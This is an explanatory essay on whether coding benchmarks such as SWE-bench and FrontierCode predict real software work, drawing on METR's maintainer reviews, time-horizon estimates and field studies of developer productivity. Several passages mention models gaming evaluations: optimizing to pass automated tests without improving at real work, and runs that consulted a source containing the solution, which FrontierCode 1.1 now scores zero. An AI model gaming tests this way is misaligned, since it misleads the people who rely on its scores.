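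Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, over part of the range, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

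Reviewers estimated that 91% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take under an hour. In an appendix to its 2026 study of code reviews, METR used these estimates to calculate models' time horizons from their SWE-bench Verified results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, had a horizon of 4 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had 50. The horizon doubled about every four months over the whole period, but only about every ten months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR warns that the tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths to give a dependable trend.

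The lengths of the horizons also differ. Claude Opus 4.5, released two months after Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours on METR's own tasks. The newer model's greater ability must explain part of the difference, but a sixfold increase in two months would be far faster than any trend. A horizon therefore also depends on which tasks are included and how people estimated the task times.

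In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that time horizons from benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in real work. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR's units and gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading models of September 2026. Data that OpenAI and Google published on their own research work imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes at the same success rate.

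Some of that gap comes from Naam's conversion, which goes well beyond what METR had measured. In October, Todd thought METR's 80% horizon was on course to reach about six hours by the end of the year, which is still 30 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Real work also includes requests that are impossible or too vague to satisfy, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the requests at every length were like that, even a perfect model could not succeed on more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would look very short. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons do not transfer directly to everyday research, but the exact ratio means little.

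### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A more direct check is to ask a software project's maintainers whether they would use a model's code. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. All the patches in the main analysis had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told who had written each patch.

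The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate to expect from a model and rescaled the results, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

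Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Claude models. METR calculated its horizon as 39 minutes based on the tests, second of the five models, but only 2 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, tied for last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on both measures, but its horizon fell from 50 minutes to 8.

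METR's study shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how many patches are ready to use, but the study is weaker evidence about what models can do. METR notes that the models had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The models also hadn't been told to meet the maintainers' standards, and better instructions might fix many of the faults. However, METR asked reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

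METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked failed patches for 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected only one. That sample is too small to rule out a much higher rate of wrong rejections, and OpenAI's audit found unfair tests in at least 82 of the 500 tasks. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failed patches, the true gap is smaller.

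It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose by 9.6 points a year less than scores from tests, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among models that held the record when they were released, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Putting the maintainers' standards into the test

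Cognition tried to build such a review into a benchmark, FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the remaining points, for qualities such as readability. Several checks go beyond ordinary tests:

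- The model's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem.
- A program checks that the patch has not changed files or added lines that the job did not need.
- A language model adapts the hidden tests to the names that the patch uses, so a correct fix does not fail over the name of a function.
- A language model also grades style against the maintainer's written criteria.

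In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The tasks have shorter instructions and cover more programming languages than those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the low scores do not reflect code quality alone.

One task asks for a new function that prints warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, but the patch scored zero because it would break if someone later changed where the function sends its text. Many maintainers would ask for a correction, which takes a minute. Scoring the patch zero makes the test stricter than a normal review, where the programmer could fix the problem and resubmit.

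Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that FrontierCode misjudges 81% fewer patches than SWE-Bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily check that figure because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes version 1.1, in which runs that consulted a source containing the solution also score zero.

FrontierCode resembles a maintainer's decision more closely than SWE-bench does. But Lu and colleagues did not test whether its scores predict which models' patches real projects merge, or which models save programmers the most time. Until somebody does, the case that its scores predict usefulness rests on the benchmark's design.

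### What happened when developers used AI

Field studies measure the results of work rather than scores. In METR's randomized trial of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they had expected it to make them faster. At the time, the best models could resolve about half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising in light of the maintainers' later verdicts.

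Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and those tools, but it is weaker evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or later models. When METR tried to repeat the work, many developers were unwilling to take on tasks they might have to do without AI. The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR's February 2026 update suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the new data weak evidence for its size and changed the design of the experiment.

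*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three randomized experiments inside companies, with 4,867 developers. Those given an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more, which may partly explain why METR's experts did not gain. But the two studies also used different tools and measures, and a count of completed tasks can rise when people split their work into smaller pieces.

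In the largest study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, using Microsoft's records of which AI tools each developer had started using. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

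For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone, the combined effects were:

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The researchers also found that the number of new apps grew across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

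Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and decide what to release, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. If this explanation is right, even a model that wrote perfect code would raise releases only a limited amount. In that case, the small rise in releases shows that publishing software depends on more than coding ability, and it isn't evidence that SWE-bench overstates that ability.

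Developers in this study chose when to adopt AI, and someone about to start a busy project may be more likely to try a new tool. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, found no difference in trend before adoption, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI as a check. These steps help reduce this bias but cannot remove it as random assignment would. The data also come mostly from public projects, leave out much of companies' internal software, and measure quality only indirectly.

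Other data suggest that code quality is a concern. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that after projects adopted coding agents, warnings from automated code checkers rose by about 18% and code complexity rose by about 39%. These increases lasted even where the gain in speed faded. They fit the maintainers' complaints in METR's study. More complex code could also slow later reviews and releases.

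### Resemblance and demonstrated prediction

The case for SWE-bench as a guide to usefulness starts with its resemblance to real work. A model that resolves an issue has done something that once required a programmer, whereas choosing the ending of a WikiHow article, as in HellaSwag, is not a task people are paid to do. A test made of real tasks leaves out fewer of the steps between a score and a practical result. Demirer and colleagues also find that the gains from AI tools grew around the launches of major new models, as one would expect if higher-scoring models were more useful.

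But those models also had higher scores on GPQA, MMLU and almost everything else, because of the common factor behind most benchmarks, so a rise in usefulness over time fits all of these tests equally well. To show that SWE-bench predicts usefulness better, researchers would have to measure how much each of a group of models helps developers, then check whether SWE-bench scores match the results more closely than GPQA or HellaSwag scores do. None of these field studies did that. METR's review comes closest, but its five models are enough only to show that SWE-bench scores are too high, not how well they rank models.

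The argument against using SWE-bench Verified scores to forecast real work is that developers have worked directly on raising them. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to improve results on the benchmark. Automated tests also suit reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for each success. A model trained this way can get better at passing tests without improving as much at work that no program can grade. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November update, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

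There is little evidence that narrow optimization has weakened the link between benchmark scores and real work over time. METR's estimate of a growing gap is statistically uncertain. The main improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which SWE-bench does not reward, and this suggests the opposite of narrow optimization. GPT-5's high test results and poor reviews fit narrow optimization better, but one model's untidy code could have many other causes.

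A benchmark's resemblance to real work can mislead in either direction. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, quite unlike research problems, and Todd expected a wide gap between solving them and having new ideas. Todd put the chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. By October 2026, soon after the best FrontierMath score reached 94%, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Software tests resemble real work much more closely, but rising scores on them have so far brought only a 30% increase in releases. Unlike a mathematical proof, which is finished once it is correct, a correct patch still has to be reviewed, released and adopted by users.
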